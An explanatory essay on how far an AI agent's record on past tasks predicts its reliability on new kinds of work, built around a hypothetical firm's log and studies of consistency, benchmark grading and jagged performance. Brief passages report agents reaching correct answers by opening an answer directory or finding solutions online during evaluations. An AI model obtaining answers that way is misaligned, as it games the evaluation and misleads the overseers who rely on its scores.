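# Whether an AI agent's track record predicts its reliability on new kinds of task

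## What it means for a track record to carry over to a new kind of task

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It can open files, run code, send messages and try again when something breaks. Firms give agents long runs of office and programming work, and someone usually records how the tasks turned out. When a new kind of work comes up, that record is the obvious evidence to consult. Philosophers and statisticians were debating versions of the question of how much such a record can predict about new work long before agents existed.

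In a hypothetical case, a firm gives an agent 200 tasks, 40 of each of five types, and a staff member judges whether each result is acceptable.

| Task type | Successes in 40 tasks |
|---|---|
| Entering invoices in the ledger | 39 |
| Scheduling meetings | 38 |
| Writing unit tests (short programs that check other code) | 36 |
| Reconciling spreadsheets (finding and explaining mismatches) | 30 |
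| Fixing small bugs | 37 |

That makes 180 successes in 200 tasks, or 90%. The firm is now considering whether to give the agent a sixth type of task, reading supplier contracts and listing every clause that departs from the firm's standard terms. Anyone can check an invoice entry in a minute, but to check a contract review, a lawyer has to reread the contract, which costs nearly as much as doing the job without the agent. Testing the agent on a few hundred contracts would therefore be expensive, so the firm would like to use the 200 earlier results to help estimate how reliably it would review them.

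### What the words mean

The software around the model (its tools, prompts, memory and control loop) is called the scaffold. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) uses "agent" to mean the model and scaffold together, and its main dataset covers 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. By this definition, the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent. A firm that swaps in a newer model or rewrites the prompts therefore has, strictly speaking, a new agent with no track record.

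A task type is a class of tasks that share a goal, inputs and a standard of success, and each of those tasks is an instance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, add a third level, the sample, which is a single attempt at an instance. The firm's track record lists the agent's past tasks with the judged outcome of each. It covers 200 instances, with one attempt at each.

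Reliability is the probability that the agent does a task of a stated kind acceptably, under stated conditions. The word is often used more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad the failures are. Transfer is the extent to which reliability in the narrower sense carries over from old kinds of task to new ones. The firm should also care about how serious the failures are, which this probability doesn't measure, since an overlooked liability clause and a misquoted date each count as one failure.

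### Why a record predicts more of the same

Predicting the result of task 201 from 180 successes in 200 is an inductive inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the basic form: a proportion p of observed Fs have been Gs; this new item is an F; so the item is probably a G. Another invoice is clearly an F. Whether a contract is one depends on what F means. If F means "task that the firm gives this agent", the contract is an F, but so would be a request to land an aeroplane. If F means "task of one of the five types", the contract is not an F and the inference does not apply to it.

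Statisticians call the missing premise exchangeability, the assumption that past and future tasks could swap places without changing what we expect. The manager is treating the tasks as exchangeable if the order of outcomes in her log makes no difference to her predictions and she would treat the next task as one more line in the log. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved that if such a sequence can go on without end, her expectations must match those of someone who thinks that every task succeeds with the same unknown probability θ, independently of the others. For s successes in n tasks, the probability of any one ordering is ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ), where F describes her uncertainty about θ before she saw any results. Past outcomes help her estimate θ, which is all she needs to predict the next task. With a common choice of F, her predicted chance of success is (s + a)/(n + a +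 b), where a and b represent her starting opinion. With both set to 1, the firm's record gives 181/202, just under 90%.

All of this holds for more tasks of the same mix. Milletarì and Kundu show why the mix matters with a population of two tasks. The agent succeeds at the first with probability 0.2 and at the second with probability 0.8. If the first comes up three times as often as the second, the agent's overall success rate is 0.35. If the proportions are reversed, the same agent's rate is 0.65. Such a difference between the tasks behind the record and the tasks now at hand is called a distribution shift, and more attempts on the old mix will not correct for it. The firm's 90% describes a workload with equal shares of the five task types, so the success rate could be different in a month of only spreadsheets.

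Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains that de Finetti took exchangeability to be a personal judgement that presupposes knowledge of the situation. On de Finetti's view, a manager who extends the 90% to contracts because she knows of no relevant difference has not yet made that judgement. By contrast, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in his early work on inductive logic, thought of such symmetries as requirements of rationality, which is close to assuming exchangeability by default whenever nobody can name a reason against it.

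### The further assumption that a new type needs

De Finetti also considered trials of different types, using two coins as his example. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) describes three cases. If the coins look exactly alike, one may pool all the tosses. If they are completely different, tosses of one give no information about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one still give information about the other, but less directly. In this middle case, tosses are exchangeable within each coin but not across the two, which statisticians call partial exchangeability. The firm's five types look like the middle case, since one coin would be unlikely to give both 39 out of 40 and 30 out of 40.

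Fortini and Petrone describe the information available for a type with no tosses as exclusively "indirect". Something has to connect the old types to the new one, and their example of clinical trials in several hospitals shows two ways to do this. If every hospital gives the same treatment, and the hospitals' names are uninformative, we may treat the hospitals themselves as exchangeable, so that a new hospital is one more draw from the same pool. If the hospitals give different doses, we can no longer treat them as exchangeable, but we can expect similar results from similar doses. The dose is a covariate, a measured feature that links one group to another.

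The firm can take either route, but each has a drawback. To treat task types as draws from a pool, it must assume that contracts came up in much the same way as the other five types. Firms tend to hand over easy, checkable work first, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. The sample is also much smaller than it looks. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. If the 400 results are treated as independent, the average has a standard error of 0.025, but accounting for there being only 20 tasks raises it to 0.073. They note that the same reasoning applies one level up, with whole scenarios as the units. The firm therefore has five observations for predicting a sixth type, not 200. Another thousand invoices would make the estimated rate for invoices more precise but add almost no information about contracts.

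The covariate route needs a feature of tasks that plays the role of the dose. The feature must be measurable before the agent attempts the tasks, and types of task with similar values must have similar success rates. Exchangeability then has to hold only for what the feature does not explain. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) makes this point about time. Tomorrow is never strictly exchangeable with today. When people treat the two as exchangeable, they usually mean that the part of the future they cannot describe from known characteristics will be uncertain in the same way as before.

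There are also options between pooling all past results and discarding them all. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026), which is about statistical estimation rather than agents, weights each past task by its relevance to the present one and includes an explicit penalty in its guarantee for departures from exchangeability. The firm could similarly give its spreadsheet results more weight than its meeting results, but it would still have to decide what makes a past task relevant.

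### Rate, rank and the single task

A manager who asks whether the agent "will be good at contracts" may have any of three predictions in mind.

She may want the agent's success rate on the new type, meaning the share of contracts in a stated population that it would review acceptably. This is the rate to use when deciding whether to hand the work over.

If she is choosing between two agents, she needs to know only how they rank on contracts. But the firm's agent could stay in first place and still fail half the time if contracts are harder than invoices for every agent on the market. An agent that leads on the old types also may not lead on the new one. Milletarì and Kundu cite a benchmark of business workflows, Thinkingbox, on which no model consistently beat the others in every scenario.

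Or she may want to know whether the agent will get a particular contract right, so that the lawyer rereads only the doubtful ones. She may not be able to tell this from a success rate. One agent might always succeed on nine contracts out of ten and always fail on the tenth, while another has a 90% chance on each, which gives both the same expected success rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently repeated runs of the same task end the same way by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. It is worth finding out what distinguishes the contract that the first agent fails on. The second agent's failures don't depend on the contract, so the lawyer would have to watch each run for signs of trouble.

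*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) makes the same distinction between a hard task and a run that is going wrong. Knowing a task's difficulty helps in deciding whether to attempt it or which model to use, but intervening partway through a run requires signals from the run itself. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) addresses task difficulty.

It estimates the chance of success on a single coding task from features of the model, the scaffold and the task, even when nobody has results for that task.

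A predictor that is good at one of these predictions can appear to be good at another. Predictors are commonly scored by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Krsteski and Meyer pooled results from many agents and gave every task the same difficulty, so their predictor had no information about the tasks. It still scored 0.715, because stronger agents succeed more often and the predictor knew which agents were stronger. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the score to 0.806, even though this predictor cannot tell which of two tasks in the same benchmark is harder.

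### How new is new?

"New" also covers a range of cases. The mildest is a new instance of a known type, such as a 41st invoice after the agent has processed 40. Here the track record carries over if tasks within the type are exchangeable, but tasks with the same name can still differ. An invoice in a foreign currency with handwritten corrections may be too unlike the first 40 for the agent's record on them to apply.

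A new task can also combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, an agent that has extracted figures from documents and compared tables may be given a contract review, in which it must extract clauses and compare them with a standard. Its record includes work similar to each part, but not the combination. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) think it highly likely that an agent at work will meet combinations of demands that its tests did not include, because testing covers so few of the tasks it will face.

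The task types furthest from the record are those with no counterpart in it. For example, if the firm asked the agent to calm an angry supplier over the telephone, none of the five types in the record would have required the abilities that matter for that call.

How new a task contract review is depends on who describes it. Described as extraction plus comparison, it is a new combination. A lawyer might object that the hard part is noticing that a harmless-looking definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a clause on page 40, and that nothing in the record resembles this. Prunty and colleagues warn of tasks that demand a "hidden" capability which the system does not reliably possess. Grading a task's novelty therefore takes judgement, and a wrong grade can make a record look more relevant than it is.

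### Three views of the inference

One view is that success carries over because it comes from a general ability. The simplest version of this idea is the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing that Krsteski and Meyer fit to agents. Each agent has one number for ability, θ (not the θ of the earlier formula), each task has one number for difficulty, β, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 90% when ability is about 2.2 higher. If the model were right, the old tasks would already have measured the agent's ability, and the firm would need to know only how difficult contracts are. If contracts were 2.2 harder than the old work, the agent's chance of success would fall from 90% to 50%.

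The opposing claim is that AI systems are jagged, meaning that their performance is uneven across tasks that people find about equally hard. Employers can assume that nearly every adult they hire shares a foundation of perception, reasoning and communication, so success at one job is evidence that a person can do many other things. Prunty and colleagues argue that it isn't safe to assume AI systems have such a foundation, and that human intuitions about where they will struggle are therefore unreliable. In the extreme case, the firm's task types would be like de Finetti's completely different coins, and an agent's record on one type would be no evidence about its reliability on another.

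The remaining view is that transfer becomes predictable once tasks are described well enough. Prunty and colleagues also hold this view, and compare an agent to a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of her attempts is of little use without knowing how high the bars were. If we know instead that she clears two metres and nothing higher, we know she will fail at three. They propose rating agents and tasks on the same list of cognitive capabilities and matching the two, though they add that the scores can be used to pick candidates for a pilot but not to replace it.

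The same people hold the last two views, and the two are consistent. Jaggedness undermines forecasts based on human impressions of similarity or on a single number for ability. It undermines forecasts based on task descriptions only if the unevenness follows no pattern that anyone can identify in advance. For example, the firm's agent succeeded on 30 of 40 spreadsheet tasks. If the ten failures came from losing track of many items at once, the firm can ask whether contracts also require tracking many items. If nobody can explain the failures, they show that the agent has weak spots but not whether contracts are one of them.

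## What a track record counts and what it leaves out

The firm's log lists 200 tasks, each marked acceptable or not acceptable, and 180 were acceptable. It helps to know how those marks came about before using the log to predict how the agent would do on contracts. If the agent repeated all 200 tasks, it might succeed on the same 180 or on a different 180. The staff member may have checked the substance of each result, or only that a program ran. The answers to some tasks may have been in a nearby folder, and the firm may have changed the agent halfway through.

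### One attempt at each task

The agent attempted each task once, and a single attempt can't show whether it would get the same result again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this stability by running agents on the same tasks repeatedly. They released a preprint in February 2026 and later a final version with newer models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

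Each model worked through two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has a short factual answer. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, and a program compares the final database with the correct one.

The team ran every task five times under identical conditions. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. In other runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agent's tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had got the task right.

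The consistency measure averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate across repeated runs of a task. A task scores 0.64 if p is 0.9 and 0 if p is 0.5. With five runs, a task can score only 1 (all runs agree), 0.36 (one run differs) or 0.04 (the runs split three to two).

A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If p is the true probability of success and K the number of runs, the expected consistency score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs. With one run, the expected score is 1 for any p, so the firm's log would get a perfect score even though one run per task can't show whether the agent is consistent.

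The formula corrects an error in the preprint, which gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. The old score therefore amounted to the share of tasks with unanimous runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the preprint, put it at 30% to 75%. Those figures are not comparable with the corrected ones on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the group's updated results. Its leaderboard gives these ranges for the 15 agents:

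| Measure | How the score works | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy on paraphrases divided by original accuracy | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Robustness to tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by original accuracy | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | Accuracy with new formats divided by original accuracy | 0.82 to 1.00 |
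| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Discrimination | AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54 to 0.75 |

Consistency should be read alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeded on 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency, because most of its failures were repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

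Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some had more trouble with reworded instructions. The lowest score was 0.76, which means the agent kept about three quarters of its accuracy when only the wording of its instructions changed. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an airline desk like the one in τ-bench allows few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can start a different search. If the firm's invoices all arrive through one form with fixed wording, the agent's 39 successes in 40 are little evidence of how it would handle contract requests that half a dozen buyers phrase in their own way.

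An agent's stated confidence could help the lawyer decide which contract reviews to reread, if it separated good work from bad. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities of success and observed frequencies, has improved in recent models. But an agent that gives 80% confidence to every task and succeeds on 80% of them is well calibrated, and its ratings don't help the lawyer find the failures. That takes discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks that succeed than on those that fail. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard got 80.0% of tasks right but had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and, in some of the newest models, got worse. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence helped most models no more than setting aside tasks at random. The agent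 also gives these ratings after it has finished, so they could at best direct the lawyer to doubtful reviews, not help decide which contracts to hand over.

Two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow base for general claims about agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also give reasons why their pessimism could be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective. High enough accuracy could make the pattern of failures irrelevant, though they think high-stakes work without supervision would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but it may still be improving quickly, since a straight line through their preprint results reaches perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

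The firm can fill this gap for its old types of work with modest effort. Rerunning eight tasks of each type five times makes 200 runs, and most of the results are quick to check. The firm would learn whether the agent fails on the same spreadsheets every time.

### Tasks that somebody could score

The log includes only tasks whose results somebody could judge. Contracts are missing partly because judging them is expensive. If agents tend to be better at work that is easy to score, the log will overstate how well the agent does on other work, however many tasks it contains.

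In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave a reason to expect automatically scored benchmarks to overstate performance in real work. Such a benchmark needs a program that takes the agent's work and returns a pass or a fail. AI companies need the same thing for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common training method in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. So anyone who can build an automatically graded test has also built something that a company could train on. Since companies train heavily on such material, Kwa argues, a test of this kind will avoid overstating performance only if it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

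Kwa's colleagues have compared automatic scores with expert judgement on programming tasks. Their larger study uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs tests on the patch, taken from the human developers' fix. In real projects, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) must also agree to merge the patch.

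In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treats that 68% as the ceiling and divides each agent's approval rate by it, so a 34% approval rate becomes a score of 50%. Adjusted approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. Counting patches at least 80% of the way to acceptance as approved gave nearly the same result.

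An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. Its work passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that these would take 26 minutes each to fix, on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The 11 patches that failed had these problems at about the same rates. The sample is very small, but it suggests that passing a test does little to predict the qualities that the test doesn't check.

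Each study judged its tasks in two ways, and both show that passing the tests is a lower standard than acceptance, but they don't show why. A human contractor with no special training on tests might also pass them and fail the review, because they had never seen the project's style rules. The agents also got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in either study dates from 2025.

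Scientific research is harder still for a program to score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, and access to the web and rented processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. On a scale where 6 is a strong accept, the agent's two papers scored 2 and 1.

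The agents handled the engineering well, repairing crashed computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents failed at deciding what was worth doing. They dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and one agent that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws in the design, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach.

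This fits Kwa's argument quite well, since a program can check whether an experiment runs but not whether it was worth running. But both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which fits the argument badly because a page limit is very easy to check automatically. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to instruction drift, in which an agent loses track of explicit instructions during a long task. Some of the difference between engineering and research may therefore come from the length or difficulty of the work and have little to do with what companies can train on.

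The study is also small. Its graders are coauthors who had answered the same questions themselves, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. No human outsider attempted the questions under the same limits. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex, reproduced nearly all the failures, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one agent.

The firm can find out how much of this applies to its own log by checking what test each success had to pass. Suppose the staff member accepted a bug fix whenever the tests passed. If a senior developer would reject half of those 37 fixes, as METR's maintainers might, the number of successes falls from 180 to about 161, or roughly 80%. A second judge is also useful, because experts disagree. Kirgis and colleagues report that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of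 the accept-or-reject decisions.

Omissions can also skew a track record. Kirgis and colleagues distrust reports of AI-written papers passing peer review because a developer can submit many and mention only the acceptances. An office log can be skewed in the same way unintentionally if staff take over the jobs that are going badly and record only those the agent finished.

### Familiar tasks and wrong marks

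An agent may also succeed because it has seen the problem before. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A score on such problems reflects both skill and memory, but memory doesn't help an agent solve unpublished problems.

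The same audit also found the opposite error, tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had such tests. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every other problem is sound. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. In September 2026, its page on SWE-bench Verified listed the benchmark as flawed.

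METR's maintainers, by contrast, looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI looked at problems that models kept failing, where broken tests would show up, while METR took a small sample from three projects. Many failures on one kind of task can therefore indicate bad grading as well as a weak agent.

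OpenAI later audited a second coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and traced such faults to how the tests are written. Developers write them to confirm one particular change, after long discussions that the problem description may leave out. The tests can then reject a different solution that works equally well. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The agents' calibration improved on the cleaned set, since a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

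Answers can also leak while the agent is at work. Princeton inspected its scaffold for GAIA and found that the agent had access to a directory containing the correct answers. In many cases the agent had also gone straight to a website that hosted them. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the human developer's solution online. A firm's private invoices are unlikely to be in training data, but an agent that can open files might find last month's finished reconciliation next to this month's.

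The Princeton inspection found that the agent had failed every GAIA task involving an Excel file because its scaffold lacked the software to read them. The failures were real, but they came from a missing component that took one repair, so they weren't evidence of poor reasoning about spreadsheets. Spreadsheets are also the firm's weakest type of work. Before treating its own ten spreadsheet failures as a warning about contracts, the firm should open a few and see what went wrong.

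Wrong marks also limit the level of reliability anyone can confirm. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, and that measuring 99% reliability would require wrong marks on far fewer than 1% of tasks. If the staff member marking the results misjudges one in 50, a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 98% of the time.

### Whether the record belongs to the same agent

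Suppose the firm moved to a newer model after task 120. The first agent succeeded on 105 of its 120 tasks (87.5%) and its successor on 75 of 80 (94%), so the combined 90% is not the success rate of either agent. If the mix of task types stayed even throughout, the current agent has done only 16 tasks of each type, and the firm knows less about it than the length of the log suggests.

A change of scaffold can matter as much as a change of model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post about METR's tests, credits much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 to new scaffolds, mainly Claude Code and Codex. This judgement is based on software engineers' experience, not a controlled comparison. Still, Princeton's missing Excel component is a small but clear case where the scaffold alone determined whether an agent could do a whole class of tasks.

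An old record keeps some of its value after an upgrade. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same weaknesses in two agents with different models and different scaffolds, and researchers have tried to estimate the contributions of model and scaffold separately. But the firm can't assume that the new agent is better at everything the old one did. Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable on Princeton's other measures. The firm could check which parts of the record still hold by rerunning a sample of old tasks after every change and recording the model version, prompts and tools with each result.

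An agent's track record can also include human help. Kirgis and colleagues documented every time they intervened: they fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended a deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable draft. An ordinary log would probably omit such help. If a bookkeeper cleared up ambiguous supplier codes before the invoices reached the agent, then the agent and the bookkeeper together achieved the 39 successes in 40. With contracts, that help would have to come from the lawyer whose time the firm is trying to save.

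## How unevenly agents perform on tasks that look alike

Suppose the firm has confirmed from its log that all 200 tasks were marked correctly and that one unchanged agent did them without help. The agent still got 39 of 40 invoices right but only 30 of 40 spreadsheets, although a bookkeeper might call both jobs routine. If such gaps are common between tasks that people find about equally hard, the manager can't infer much from contract review's similarity to the old work.

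### The consultants' experiment

The idea of a "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*) randomly assigned the consultants to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

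About half the consultants (385) developed a new shoe and a plan to sell it in 18 steps, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The other 373 studied a spreadsheet and interview notes, then advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. Senior staff at the consultancy helped design both tasks to be realistic and similarly complex.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
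|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: average quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: share of steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe task, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe as inside the frontier, consultants with AI also reached the last step about 25% sooner. The brand task was outside the frontier. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given only the instructions and the files. Consultants with GPT-4 were, on average, 19 percentage points less likely to pick the right brand than those without it.

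The last row of the table is a reason not to rely on skimming to check an agent's work. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong. Similarly, an agent's contract review that misses a clause could read better than a correct one written by a tired lawyer.

The experiment can't show how often realistic work falls outside the frontier, because the team tested and adjusted both tasks beforehand until GPT-4 could do the shoe task and struggled with the brand task. It also included only one task outside the frontier, and its results describe people using AI, not AI working alone. But the team didn't design how the consultants responded. Many relied on GPT-4's answer where it was wrong, even though they were working in their own field and didn't have to use it.

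### Putting a number on the spread

To measure jaggedness, one has to compare results on very different tests. A score of 41% could be poor on one test and excellent on another. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, therefore express each score by its distance from the human average, counted in human standard deviations:

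z = (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation among people. The method clips z at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result can't swamp the rest. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task has an index of 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin everywhere.

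Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with AIME 2025, a mathematics contest of 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, J is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.5. The newer model's index is lower because it improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

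Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only as an illustration. The drop from 1.50 to 0.91 comes entirely from one set of puzzles, so it doesn't measure performance on writing, planning or contracts. The human scores for mathematics also come from people who enter contests, while those for ARC-AGI-1 come from a broader group. If ordinary adults had set the mathematics baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have hit the limit of 3, and its index would have been about 2.

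Both tests also have a maximum score. A model that solved every problem on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and therefore an index of 0.47, even though it never failed. So part of any fall in the index may come from a model reaching the maximum score. Using more tasks would help, but someone would still have to choose them, and the same model could look jagged on one list but not on another. Morris and colleagues discuss three possible lists, which cover cognitive abilities, practical skills, and the work people give to AI.

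The firm can't calculate such an index from its log because it has no human scores. Its staff might also get only 75% of those spreadsheets right. If so, the agent's weakest type of work is hard for people too, and its lower score there isn't a sign of jaggedness.

### Differences between kinds of work, and noise

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. People managed 90.1%. The two results may not describe a single system, because the clock score belongs to whichever model did best on that test. The same is true of the report's figures for robots, which succeeded 89.4% of the time in a simulated benchmark but completed only 12% of real household tasks. The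 gap between those figures reflects the difference between simulation and real homes as much as a difference between abilities.

Such figures also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the best accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. The clock result comes from a report published in early 2026, and later models may read clocks better.

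*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which gives sixteen models the same 555 tasks in business software, is more informative about individual agents doing office work. On average, the models succeeded on 90% of onboarding tasks, 77% of travel tasks and 56% of customer support tasks. All sixteen did worse on customer support than on the benchmark as a whole. The gap between the easiest and hardest kinds of work (34 percentage points) was wider than the gap between the best and worst models (19 points).

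Some of these differences could be chance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose systems vary widely between tasks and also give inconsistent outputs when the input is identical. Separating the two requires running the same tasks more than once. *CRM-Agent-Bench* ran its tasks three times, and its best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between rounds, which is too small to explain a gap of 34 points.

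The repeated rounds also show that the model has persistent trouble with certain tasks, although some of its failures are due to chance. If every task had the same 85.5% chance of success, the model would have solved about 63% of them in all three rounds (0.855³). It actually solved 78% (434 tasks) in all three, and succeeded on only about one in three attempts at the other 121.

Small samples alone can make performance look uneven. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports three models' average scores by occupation, including 0.97 for operations research analysts and 0.84 for office technicians. This is weak evidence that AI does worse at the simpler job, because the office technician score comes from eight questions, and a single wrong answer could account for nearly the whole gap. Those questions also cover only one of the eight work activities relevant to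 the job. *APEX-Agents* (2026) uses a larger sample of 160 tasks for each of three professional jobs, which keeps the standard error of each job's success rate to at most 4 percentage points.

If the firm's agent had a true success rate of 90% on every type of task, it would typically succeed on 36 of the 40 tasks of each type, give or take two. The results for invoices, meetings, unit tests and bug fixes fit that rate reasonably well, but 30 successes on spreadsheets is about three standard deviations too low. The log is therefore good evidence that the agent is weaker at spreadsheets, but poor evidence that it is better at invoices than at bug fixes.

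### Changing one detail

Spreadsheet and invoice tasks differ in many ways, so a gap in an agent's performance between them doesn't show which difference matters. A sharper test changes only one feature of a task. In the Princeton runs that changed only the wording of the instructions, some agents lost up to a quarter of their accuracy.

Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, describes a test by Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. Weeraman told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. That would be sensible advice for almost any other errand at that distance, but he needed the car at the shop.

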